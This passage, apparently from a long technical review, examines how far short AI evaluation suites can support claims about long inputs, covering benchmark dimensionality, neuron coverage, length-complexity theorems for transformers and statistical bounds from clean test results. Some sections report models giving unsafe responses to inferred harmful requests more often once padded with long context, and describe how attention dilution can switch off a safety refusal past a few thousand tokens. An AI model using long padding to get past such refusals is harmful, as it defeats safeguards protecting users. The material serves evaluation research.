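The measure can detect an effect of length only if the table has separate columns for the same task at different lengths. For two columns with correlation r, the formula becomes 2/(1 + r²). The HELMET scores at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens had a correlation of 0.63, which gives 2/1.40, or 1.43, so entering both lengths adds 0.43 of a dimension to what one length provides. If a developer averages the two into one column, the result falls to 1. The measure also can't detect that a suite has no long tests, since ten unrelated short benchmarks would still score the maximum of 10.

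Wang tries to calculate how much a suite could be missing, using a theory that borrows from stereology, the study of solid objects through flat slices. The theory treats each benchmark as a measurement of a model's capabilities from one direction, so two models with equal scores can still differ in directions that nobody measured. The largest possible difference within the measured dimensions shrinks roughly in proportion to m^(−1/(d − 1)), where m is the number of benchmarks and d is the effective dimensionality. With d = 5, halving that difference takes 16 times as many benchmarks.

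The result depends on the strong assumptions that scores change smoothly and almost linearly with capability and that the set of capabilities is convex, which rules out dips in a model's profile. Weak spots at particular context lengths could violate both assumptions. Wang also expects safety benchmarks, which the data do not include, to fit the linear model less well.

The numerical estimates are not informative either. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, Wang puts the possible difference at 21.2 standardised units, 123 times the gap between the top two models. But the calculation assumes every profile lies within 5.05 units of the centre, so no two profiles can be more than 10.1 units apart. An estimate above that maximum does not measure the size of the blind spot. The same is true of the estimates for the other two sets.

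A simpler experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks in half 500 times and ranked 148 models on each half. In 92 per cent of the splits, the two halves put different models first. Some differences were likely because the leading models had very similar scores, but the result shows that a ranking can depend heavily on which benchmarks a suite includes. The experiment measures changes in rank, not failures that a suite missed, and Wang states that no claim about deployed models follows from the theory.

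### Active neurons

Software developers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests run, because a bug in a line that never runs will go unnoticed. In 2017, a testing system called DeepXplore carried this idea over to neural networks. In its basic form:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed a threshold in at least one test / all neurons

Some later versions divide each neuron's usual range into intervals and count how many the tests reach, and others count the neurons that a test pushes outside the range seen in training. The analogy with software, where a line of code either runs or doesn't, is loose because a network's output depends on many neurons together. An input can put every neuron at a level that some test has already reached and still produce a new combination of levels.

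Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested whether such measures help to find faults in language models. They applied seven coverage criteria to six older models, from BERT to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 inputs that a model had classified correctly. They then added 5,000 slightly altered inputs, either all ones the model now got wrong or all ones it still got right. In one example, the model still answered correctly when "How" became "Htow" but not when "medicine" became "medicwne".

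On average, inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than harmless ones. If coverage reflected faults, the difference should have been much larger. For the criterion that counts neurons outside their training range, in models of the same general design as current chatbots, harmless changes added 21.6 points and those that caused errors added 22.1. Almost all of the increase came from adding new text, whether or not it caused errors.

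A test suite can reach full coverage without being thorough. At the lowest threshold, the 5,000 inputs that BERT classified correctly activated every neuron, giving 100 per cent coverage without revealing any errors. Thousands of slightly different inputs would have produced errors.

Coverage was more useful as a guide for generating tests. Ren and colleagues made 10,000 altered inputs at random, and 15.89 per cent of them caused errors. They then repeated the process but kept inputs that increased coverage as starting points for further changes. With three criteria combined, the share rose to 20.45 per cent, or 456 more errors from the same number of inputs. With the basic criterion alone, there were only 15 more errors than with random changes. The guided search takes longer to compute, and the researchers consider the benefit small for the extra computing time.

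The criteria were also fairly good at measuring variety. The researchers compared a varied set of inputs with sets made by slightly altering a few originals, and coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 44 of 56 cases. A developer can therefore use neuron coverage as a sign that a suite is repetitive, though it gives little indication of whether the suite finds errors.

None of this work tests long inputs. Ren and colleagues truncated most texts to 128 tokens and those in one dataset to 256. They also averaged each neuron's activation over all tokens, so a strong activation on one sentence in a long document would barely change the average, as in concept coverage.

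Using the highest activation instead would not reveal that long inputs are missing. A thousand texts of 100 tokens give each neuron as many chances to pass the threshold as one text of 100,000 tokens, so enough short tests could reach full coverage. The criteria also leave out the queries and keys that determine how a model divides its attention, so dilution would affect coverage only indirectly, through the output of the attention layers. Ren and colleagues suggest including queries and keys in future criteria.

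### Does higher coverage mean fewer missed failures?

None of these studies shows that a suite with higher coverage misses fewer failures. A direct test would compare many suites of equal size but different coverage, and count how many known failures each one misses. Those failures would have to come from a separate source, such as much larger tests or records of real use. The suites must be the same size because larger ones usually have higher coverage and also find more failures, so the two would rise together even if coverage itself made no difference. The guided search by Ren and colleagues comes closest, since it compares equal numbers of inputs, but it measures how efficiently a search finds errors, not what a finished suite misses.

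For grid coverage, results on refusals already show that a higher figure can go with a worse suite. In Fu and colleagues' tests of stated and inferred harmful requests, the share of GPT-oss-120b's responses that were not safe was:

| | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stated request | 0% | 2% |
| Inferred aim | 9% | 60% |

A suite with tests in every cell except the last has 75 per cent coverage, but the highest failure rate it can find is 9 per cent. A suite with tests only in the first and last cells has 50 per cent coverage, but it finds the last cell's failure rate of 60 per cent. The second suite is better because it includes the combination that is hardest for the model. Its designers could not have identified that combination from the coverage figure. They would have needed a reason to expect failures there, or a few trial runs in each cell before placing the rest of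 their tests.

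## What can short tests prove in principle?

Some programs are simple enough that their behaviour on short inputs determines their behaviour on long ones, so a suite with no long inputs could still support a claim about long inputs. Theorists have studied when this holds for simple machines since the 1950s, and more recently for idealised transformers. They ask whether there is a length for which correct behaviour on every input up to that length guarantees correct behaviour on all longer inputs. Such a length exists for many kinds of program, but it depends on how much the program can remember, and it is usually far too great for exhaustive testing.

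### Machines with a known number of states

The simplest case is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each token it reads moves it to a state that depends only on the current state and that token. Every state has an output, such as "refuse" or "comply", and the machine's answer to an input is the output of its final state. The current state is therefore the machine's only record of what it has read.

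Suppose the system under test is such a machine with m states, and correct behaviour is described by another with n states. If the two machines differ on any input, they differ on some input of at most m + n − 2 tokens. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) note in *Remarks on Separating Words* that this bound follows from the usual method for simplifying such machines and cannot be lowered. A tester who knows m and n, and who tries every input up to that length without finding a difference, has proved that the machines agree on all inputs of any length.

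The proof, in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025), sorts the m + n states of both machines into groups. It starts with two groups, the states that refuse and the states that comply. In each round, two states in the same group separate if some token leads them into different groups. Each round extends the inputs considered by one token. If a round splits no group, no later round will, because it would apply the same rule to the same groups. Each split adds at least one group, and there can be at most m + n groups, so at most m + n − 2 rounds split anything. If the two starting states are still together after those rounds, no input of any length separates them.

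A simple pair of machines reaches this limit. One always refuses and needs only one state. The other refuses until it has read L tokens and complies from then on, so it needs L + 1 states to count from 0 to L. The formula gives 1 + (L + 1) − 2 = L, which is the length at which the machines first differ. If L is 100,000, a tester could try every input of up to 99,999 tokens and see only refusals.

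Counting to L = 100,000 takes only 17 bits of memory, which give 2^17, or 131,072, possible values. The sufficient test length grows with the number of states rather than the number of bits, and each added bit doubles the number of possible states. A machine with 300 bits can have about 10^90 states.

Engineers face the same problem in conformance testing, where they check from the outside whether a system matches its specification. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that a tester who can't look inside a system usually has no sensible way to put an upper limit on how many states it has, because a single extra yes-or-no variable can double the number. Allowing for more states requires many more tests. In the W-method, a classic procedure, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of input symbols raised to the power e + 1, where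 e is the number of states the system may have beyond those of its specification (*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the formula). With two symbols, this factor is about 2 million for 20 extra states and 2 trillion for 40.

The W-method needs so many tests because it has to catch every possible faulty machine, including one that complies only after an exact sequence of symbols. The counter is much easier to catch because a single input of 100,000 tokens reveals it, whatever the tokens are, although no set of shorter inputs does.

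### Length complexity

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, extend the idea to other kinds of program. They define the length complexity of a set of functions F as:

N(F) = the smallest n such that any two different functions in F give different answers on some input of at most n tokens

If all the tests are shorter than N(F), at least two different functions in the set F give identical results on every test, so the tests can't show which of the two a system computes. For finite-state machines with at most c states, N(F) is at most 2c − 2. Chen and colleagues were studying how long a learner's training examples need to be, but the definition applies equally well to testing.

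A finite set of functions always has a finite length complexity, because there are finitely many pairs of different functions and each pair first differs at some finite input length. To use the length complexity, a tester has to compute it or an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two programs of the given kind always produce the same answers.

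One direction of the proof is short. If someone can calculate a sufficient length for programs of a given size, they can compare two such programs by running both on every input up to that length. If the outputs match on all of those inputs, they match on every longer input too.

For the other direction, suppose a procedure for deciding equivalence exists. We can then list all programs up to the given size, use the procedure to discard equivalent pairs, and search for the first difference in each remaining pair. Every search ends because each remaining pair differs on some input, and the longest of these first differences is the length complexity.

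No such procedure exists for some kinds of program. Context-free grammars, for example, are sets of rules that describe nested structures, such as the brackets in computer code. No procedure can decide in general whether two of them describe the same strings. A sufficient test length exists for grammars of each size, but it grows with grammar size faster than any function a computer could calculate.

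### Programs that count

Theorists use a small programming language called C-RASP to study transformers. A C-RASP program counts how many tokens so far meet a condition, adds and subtracts such counts, and compares the result with a constant. It can then count the positions where that comparison held. The program's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another. A program of depth one can check whether an input has more a's than b's. Depth two is enough to check that brackets balance and are never nested more than four deep, because the program can compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets at every position and then count the positions where there are too many of either.

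Programs of depth one have a manageable length complexity. Chen and colleagues studied programs that read zeros and ones and answer yes if:

a × (number of ones) − b × (number of tokens) − d > 0

Here a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, the program checks whether ones are in the majority. The length complexity of these programs grows no faster than T², but it must grow at least as fast as T. If d is raised to 100, for example, the same program answers yes only if ones outnumber zeros by more than 100, so on inputs of up to 100 tokens it is indistinguishable from a program that always answers no. For a restricted kind of depth-two program with K counts in its first layer, the upper bound is T raised to a power that grows with K.

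*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without those restrictions, no procedure can calculate a sufficient test length for C-RASP programs of depth two or more. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation, such as x² − 61y² = 1, has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists in 1970. Yang and colleagues convert each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts an input only if the input encodes a solution.

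In this code, each variable is a symbol, and its value is the number of times the symbol occurs. The program can check x + y = z by comparing counts directly. It can't multiply two counts, so multiplication requires a pattern. With capital letters as a second set of symbols, the input for 3 × 2 = 6 is:

xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY

It contains three x's, two y's and six z's. At each y, the program checks that the z's so far exceed the Z's by the number of x's. At each Y, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's are equal again. Each y therefore comes with as many z's as there are x's, so the number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's.

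Every equation breaks down into additions, multiplications and constants, and a single depth-two program can check all of them. This program differs from a program that rejects every input only if the equation has a solution, and the shortest input on which the two programs differ encodes a solution. If a tester could calculate an input length sufficient to tell programs of this size apart, they could determine whether the equation has a solution by trying every input up to that length. No general method can determine whether an equation has a solution.

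The first difference may appear only on a very long input, even for a short program. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive integers has x = 1,766,319,049. An input that encodes this solution must repeat the symbol for x² more than 3 × 10^18 times, so testing every input of up to 10^18 tokens would find no such solution.

The result applies to transformers because earlier work showed that C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same sets of strings as one idealised type of transformer of equal depth. This type rounds most of its numbers to a fixed number of bits, but doesn't round inside the attention operation, so it can average over an input of any length without losing the contribution of single tokens. There is no computable test length for these transformers when they have two or more layers. This doesn't contradict the two-layer result of Chen and colleagues, because their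 restricted programs can't compare a difference between counts with a fixed constant. Yang and colleagues prove that those programs can't recognise brackets with limited nesting.

### When a short input can stand in for a long one

The first bounds for transformers themselves were positive. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) takes two small transformers and any long input, and constructs a short input on which each transformer gives nearly the same output as on the long one. This construction makes short tests informative, because if the two transformers agree on all short inputs, they must also nearly agree on the long one.

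The construction for one layer relies on rounding. In this idealised model, attention scores are proportional to the logarithm of the input length, so on long inputs every token below the top score gets a weight that rounds to zero. The output is a plain average over the tokens with the top score, so the short input only has to contain those tokens in nearly the same proportions as the long input.

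Up to a constant factor, the sufficient length is the larger of two terms. The first is 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits and γ is the smallest gap between scores before scaling with length. With 16 bits, a gap of 1 gives 65,536 tokens and a gap of 0.5 gives about 4.3 billion. The second term includes the sixth power of the vocabulary size, which is 10^30 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In the experiments, attention in small transformers could settle on the top-scoring tokens at shorter lengths than the first term suggests. The error levelled off as test inputs grew beyond the training length, and it levelled off at a lower value after training on longer inputs.

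Izzo and colleagues also give a bound for two layers, but they assume that a small change in a layer's input changes its output only slightly. The known ways of turning C-RASP programs into transformers all need abrupt steps, which seem necessary for checking that two counts are exactly equal. The assumption therefore seems to exclude the programs that make the length uncomputable.

A tester can't always preserve the proportions of a long input in a short one. Suppose a 20-token harmful request makes up 0.02 per cent of a 100,000-token context. If the model doesn't attend to the rest of the text, the tester can leave it out. If the rest competes for attention, as it seems to in guard models, the test has to keep the request's share the same, but 0.02 per cent of a 1,000-token input is only a fifth of a token. Fitting in the whole request at that share takes all 100,000 tokens.

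### Transformers that can only count up to a limit

Real computers also round inside the attention operation. As the context grows, the weight of a single token can round to zero, so a transformer can count only up to some limit. Yang and colleagues show that these fixed-precision transformers correspond to C-RASP programs that add counts but never subtract them. A sufficient test length can be computed for these programs, but it grows exponentially with program size.

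The proof replaces numbers with statements about order. For example, the requirement of at least three a's becomes a requirement for an a with another a somewhere before it, which has another a somewhere before it. Logicians had already shown that if any string satisfies a formula of this kind, then so does one whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the formula. But the rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the program, because a number like 100,000 takes 17 binary digits to write and about 100,000 nested statements to express through order.

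The bound can't be made much smaller, as essentially the same 17-bit counter shows. If a is the only symbol, a program that accepts only inputs with exactly 100,000 a's differs from a program that rejects everything on just one string, which is 100,000 tokens long. Similarly, a single transformer layer with p bits of precision can detect whether an input contains at least 2^p a's. With 16 bits, the output changes at 65,536 tokens, and with 20 bits, it changes at about a million.

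### Many short strings or fewer long ones

All these bounds assume a test of every input up to the sufficient length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also covers random samples, and calculates how the number of strings in a sample trades off against their length. Its results are for fixed-precision transformers with any number of layers and no information about token positions.

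They first prove that if two such transformers agree on every string up to a certain length C, they agree on all strings. The proof tracks both transformers with a single "difference machine", which enters a final state as soon as their outputs differ. The machine can stay in a state, but it can't return to one it has left, because a transformer adds to its stored keys and values as it reads and never removes any. C is an upper limit on the number of state changes.

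Suppose the two transformers first disagree after 100,000 tokens. If we delete every token that left the difference machine's state unchanged, at most C tokens remain. On this shorter string, the machine goes through the same state changes and reaches the same disagreement. So if the transformers disagree on any long string, they also disagree on some string of at most C tokens.

The known limits on C are enormous for models of realistic size. Henry and colleagues use the smaller result of two formulas. The first includes the number of values a stored number can take, raised to the power of an attention head's dimension plus one. With 65,536 values and 128 dimensions, that term is about 10^621. The second depends on the vocabulary size and the number of layers, and with 100,000 tokens it gives more than 10^340 even under very favourable assumptions about its constant. They present their results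 as rates of growth and don't claim realistic numbers for particular models.

The rates are still informative. Suppose a learner has trained on N random strings of up to K symbols, from an alphabet of s symbols, and makes no errors on them. With high probability, its error rate on longer strings is at most:

constant / (N × P(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C))

The second factor in the denominator is the probability of at least C successes in K independent attempts, each with a 1/s chance of success. Until the difference machine reaches a state it can never leave, at least one of the s symbols moves it forward, so a random symbol has at least a 1/s chance of doing so. The factor is therefore a lower limit on the chance that a random string of K symbols brings the machine to such a state. For a fixed error limit, the number of strings needed is proportional to 1/P(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C).

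The table shows results for two symbols and C = 20. The base sample is the number of strings that would be enough if every string took the machine to its last state.

| String length (K) | Probability | Strings needed, as a multiple of the base sample | Total symbols, for each string in the base sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000001 | 1,048,576 | 21 million |
| 25 | 0.002 | 491 | 12,300 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 20 | 608 |
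| 40 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 71 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 53 |
| 60 | 0.997 | 1.00 | 60 |

A string of 20 symbols takes the machine to its last state only if every symbol is right, which happens about once in a million strings. Doubling the length to 40 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 590,000. Beyond about 50 symbols, greater length no longer reduces that number, because nearly every string reaches the last state. Strings shorter than 20 symbols can't reach it, so no number of them gives any guarantee.

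Henry and colleagues also prove that the error is about this large for some tasks, so a tighter proof could not remove the trade-off there. They then trained ordinary small transformers on tasks such as detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared, and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. They kept only the runs with perfect accuracy on the training data, to match the theorem's assumption. As the theory predicts, longer training strings could replace a much larger number of short ones, and tasks that need a larger transformer required longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained model mattered much less than the bounds suggest, so the bounds probably overstate its effect.

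### From learning to testing

In these theorems, a learner tries to match a target function. To apply them to testing, we treat the model as the learner and the specification, a complete description of correct behaviour, as the target. The theorems then apply only if the specification is a small function of the same kind as the model.

The rule "Refuse everything" meets this condition, but "Refuse requests that would substantially help someone cause harm" has no known description of this kind. Testers normally have people or judge models assess individual responses, and nobody knows how large a program must be to reproduce their verdicts on every possible input. Without an upper bound on that size, a tester cannot calculate C.

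If the specification is small enough, the difference machine also gives a guarantee about a finished model. Of the random strings that eventually lead to a failure, at least a fraction P(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C) do so within the first K symbols. The failure rate on longer strings is therefore at most the rate at length K divided by that fraction.

Suppose there are two symbols, C = 20, and a model fails on 0.1 per cent of random strings of length K. If K is 40, the model can fail on at most 0.18 per cent of longer strings. This limit rises to 2 per cent if K is 30 and 49 per cent if K is 25. If K is 20, the calculation gives no useful limit. Sampling error in the measured failure rate at length K is a separate statistical problem.

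### How far the theorems apply to models in use

Exhaustive testing is impossible even for very short prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take more than 10^33 years.

Real models have finite context windows, so undecidability is not a problem for them. A window of a million tokens allows about 10^5,000,000 possible inputs, and a computer with unlimited time could check them all. Tests up to the full window length are therefore sufficient in principle, but this doesn't show that shorter tests are. A finite window also makes some of the theoretical failures irrelevant. A model that can read at most a million tokens will never reach a failure that appears only after 10^18 tokens, but it can reach one that appears at 100,000.

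The positive result for many layers leaves out the position information that most current models use. The usual method is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) describe exactly what such a transformer could compute at every length if its rotations repeated after a fixed number of positions. It could do everything it could do without position information, and also check such things as whether a token's position is even.

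The rotations used in practice never repeat, so that description doesn't apply to them. They let a model look back a fixed number of tokens, but only within a range that depends on its numerical precision. In experiments with small transformers, Jerad and colleagues tried seven settings of conventional RoPE, and none let a model reliably recognise even-length strings longer than those in training. On two tasks that require access to distant symbols, models with any of the seven settings did worse than models with no position information. Henry and colleagues extend their bounds to models in which some attention heads see only a fixed number of recent tokens. This restriction is similar to a preference for nearby text, but it isn't RoPE.

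Their trade-off also assumes random, equally likely symbols, although they extend it to some other distributions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and C = 20, the most efficient length would be at least 2 million random tokens. A tester who knew which 20 tokens mattered could write them in the right order, so real tests can be much more efficient than random ones.

Short tests can also be much less informative. Izzo and colleagues point out that no bound on the average error can exist if long inputs consist of tokens that never occur in short ones. Agent runs come close to this case because they contain tool results and error messages, which are almost absent from a suite of single questions.

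All these bounds also describe the worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. Demaine and colleagues give an example from the inverse problem of finding a small machine that distinguishes two given strings. Some pairs require large machines, but for two random strings of equal length, four states are enough on average. A bias towards simple functions would also make short tests more informative. One learner that Henry and colleagues analyse chooses at random among all the parameter settings that fit its training data. Simple functions tend to correspond to more settings, so this learner is more likely to choose a simple function. If real training has a similar bias, a model that has always refused in short contexts is more likely to have learned "always refuse" than "refuse until token 100,000".

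This argument is weaker for transformers than it looks, because a transformer doesn't need a counter to change its behaviour with length. Suppose a safety instruction has an attention score of 8, like the relevant token in the earlier dilution example, and the model refuses only while the instruction's attention weight stays above 0.35, the threshold in Liu's retrieval trials. The weight falls below 0.35 once the context holds about 5,500 other tokens. This switch needs only one attention score and a threshold, and no test with a context of 5,000 tokens or fewer would reveal it.

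## How much evidence about long inputs does a sample of tests give?

Nobody can test every input, so developers test a sample and generalise from it. If no test fails, they can use statistics to estimate how high the failure rate could still be, but only for inputs like the ones in the sample.

### What a clean result proves

If a model fails on a proportion p of inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent, since a higher failure rate would produce a clean result even less often:

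upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983. After 300 tests with no failures the bound is 1 per cent, and a single failure would raise it to about 1.6 per cent.

The bound applies only to the population the tests came from. Suppose all 300 tests were short, and 10 per cent of requests in use are long. The results don't rule out that the model fails on every long input, so the bound on its overall failure rate is:

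0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

Ten times as many short tests would lower this only to 10.1 per cent. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on harm under another, unless some assumption links the two.

A random sample of real requests can be used to bound the overall failure rate. If 300 such requests include 30 long ones and the model passes them all, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is about 1 per cent. The bound for long inputs alone is still 9.5 per cent, because only 30 of the tests used long inputs. A developer who wants to certify an agent for long tasks needs the bound for long inputs.

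### Assumptions that would link short and long inputs

Each assumption in the table would let short tests support a claim about long inputs. A tester can check all of them by running the same items at several lengths.

| Assumption about failure | What short tests would then give | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not rise with length | The same upper bound for long inputs | Run each item at both lengths and count those that pass only when short |
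| It rises smoothly with length | A curve to extend | Fit the curve at shorter lengths and compare its forecast with results at the longest |
| It depends only on the last part of the context | A bound for long inputs with the same kinds of ending | Keep the ending, replace everything before it and compare the outputs |

Checking the first assumption takes many tests when failures are rare. If none of 300 sampled items passes when short but fails when long, the share of all items that do so is at most 1 per cent. But this check requires 300 long tests, and if the model passed them all, they would bound the long failure rate directly. The check therefore reduces the number of long tests needed only if its result also applies to another behaviour or model, which is doubtful given how differently models' refusals changed with padding.

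When failures are common, paired tests are efficient because each item serves as its own control. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used chains of small calculations in which the model multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step one. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length, and got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long runs. It got those steps right more often in the short version for 65 chains and in the long version for 17. These two counts should have been about equal if length made no difference.

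The drop recurred in three new sets of chains, one with a different model. In one repeat with Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. The longer lists also led the model to write 42 per cent more output, so the extra reasoning may have caused some of the errors. This is one artificial test of ability, with inputs far below 100,000 tokens, but it shows that "failure does not rise with length" can be false even for a small increase in length.

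Assuming that failures rise smoothly with input length is a weaker assumption, but it can also be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MiMo-v2-Flash had modest losses at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, then collapsed at 64,000, which a curve fitted to the first two results would not have predicted. When failures are rare, the tests may find none, which leaves no curve to fit. Clean results at every tested length are equally compatible with a failure rate that stays flat and one that rises suddenly just beyond the longest test.

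The third assumption is false whenever the model needs something from earlier in the context. Sinha and colleagues found that removing older turns reduced self-conditioning in models that answer without reasoning first, so the older turns had been affecting the answers.

Even when the assumption is true, the short tests need to include the endings that trigger a failure. In a 400-step bookkeeping task from *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B had to number each record. When the researcher raised one number in the model's earlier output by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A test containing only the last few lines could probably reproduce this, but only if its designer thought to include a wrong number.

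### What a million tokens buys

The same token budget allows far fewer long tests than short ones. The table shows how many tests fit in a million input tokens, and the bound if the model passes them all.

| Tokens per test | Tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% |

If a model passes all ten tests in a sample, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 30 per cent by the rule of three, or 26 per cent by the exact formula. To bound the failure rate at 1 per cent, a developer needs about 300 tests with no failures. With 100,000-token inputs, that is about 30 million tokens.

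Dividing the token budget between short and long tests works better than using it all on one length. Suppose again that 10 per cent of requests are long, with 100,000 tokens each, and the rest have 1,000. If the developer runs only short tests, the overall bound is 0.9 × 0.3% + 10%, or 10.3 per cent. With 300 short tests and seven long ones, which also use a million tokens, the bounds are 1 per cent for short inputs and 35 per cent for long ones, so the overall bound is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 35%, or 4.4 per cent. Seven long tests are very weak evidence about long inputs, but here they lower the overall bound more than another 700 short tests would.

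Putting many requests after the same long text saves computation, but the results are then no longer independent, because a text that confuses the model may spoil every request that follows it. Kaur gives the standard correction for groups of m related tests whose results have a correlation of ρ:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 requests are divided evenly among five texts, m is 20. The requests then count as about 34 independent tests if the correlation is 0.1, and as fewer than ten if it is 0.5. Either is more than the five tests that one request per text would give. The correction is approximate, and the developer has to estimate the correlation from the results, which is hard if nothing fails.

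### Small risks add up over a run

An agent can fail at any step of a run. If the risk is 0.1 per cent at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

A tester who sees no failure in 300 single-step tests has bounded the risk of failure at 1 per cent per step. At that rate, a 1,000-step run would almost certainly contain a failure. To bound the failure rate of whole runs at 1 per cent, the tester must bound the risk per step at about 0.001 per cent, which takes some 300,000 single-step tests without a failure.

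Testing 300 complete runs gives the same bound, and those runs also contain 300,000 steps. Single-step tests therefore save tokens only because each has a shorter context. They also require the assumption that the steps are independent and equally risky, which tests of complete runs don't.

Steps in one run share a task, a context and a history, so they are rarely independent. This can make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent fails once per 1,000 steps on average, but its failures come in bursts of ten. About 10% of 1,000-step runs then contain a failure, rather than the 63% the formula gives. The formula is too optimistic if the risk grows during the run and the tester measured it near the start.

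How often complete runs fail also depends on how often agents recover from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which a sound run has a 3 per cent chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5 per cent chance per step of failing for good. About 10 per cent of runs are still going after 100 steps if agents never recover, compared with about 60 per cent if they have a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test of single steps can't establish how often complete runs fail, even if it measures the error rate perfectly.

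### How errors build on earlier errors

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task shows that accuracy on the first step may be a poor guide to accuracy over a longer run. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step would not have reached that point until step 69. Self-conditioning explains part of the decline.

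The bookkeeping task separates several kinds of error. Besides numbering each record, the model had to add two figures and flag any code it had seen before. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19 per cent per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1 per cent in the next 200. A tester who stopped at step 200 and assumed a constant rate would expect about 32 per cent of the runs that were still correct to go wrong by step 400, whereas the higher rate gives 89 per cent.

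The rise does not show that errors caused further errors. Some repeats were 150 or 300 steps apart, and these could occur only late in a run. The model also reported new codes as repeats once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second. For codes that recurred after 5 or 40 steps, it missed no more repeats late in a run than early on.

The numbering, by contrast, was correct in all 8,000 steps. If those steps were independent, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.04 per cent. But they came from only 20 runs, and 20 runs without an error give an upper bound of 14 per cent on the share of runs with one. When the researcher inserted irrelevant text before each step, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs. Neither bound applies to prompts with this added text, and no prompt in the experiments exceeded 25,000 tokens.

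Agent runs with real tools show a related pattern. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models on 108 tasks, with three runs of each task. A tool call counted as off-path if fewer than half of the successful runs by other model families used that tool. After one off-path call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path. Successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task showed no clear difference in how closely they followed the usual path until three quarters of the way through, so a test of only the first half would have missed the difference.

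Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift. That may be right, but an off-path call isn't necessarily an error. An agent that chooses an unusual but workable tool may call it several times in a row, which would produce the same statistic.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to look for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the main set of 88 runs, the error typically entered 18 per cent of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 72 per cent of all 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. A shortened test could therefore include the error but end before it caused a visible failure. Because the sample has only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents make an early error and correct it.

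### Why success curves do not show the risk within a task

Many researchers infer an agent's risk of failing at each step from a curve that plots its success rate against task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that METR's data fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord called the evidence only suggestive, and in 2026 he withdrew the hypothesis because newer fits suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on.

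Zhao proves that such curves can't establish a decline either, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks have a constant risk of 1 per cent per step and the other half 10 per cent, the average risk at the first step is 5.5 per cent. After 30 steps most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the remaining runs is about 1.5 per cent, even though the risk within each task never changed.

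Repeating each task provides more information. If the risk of failure is constant within every task, two runs of a task have the same chance of both succeeding as one run of a similar task twice as long. For most leading models in METR's data, both runs succeeded more often than this predicts, which suggests that the risk rises within tasks. But this conclusion assumes that the early steps of long tasks are as easy as those of short ones, and Zhao's own experiment shows that this can be false. The result also disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

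A benchmark can provide better evidence by recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint and using tasks that begin with the same steps but differ in length.

### What red-team results may claim

In a red-team test, people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur's July 2026 analysis calculates how far a clean result should change somebody's belief about the model. It does this by working out how much less likely a clean result would be at a stated harm rate than at half that rate.

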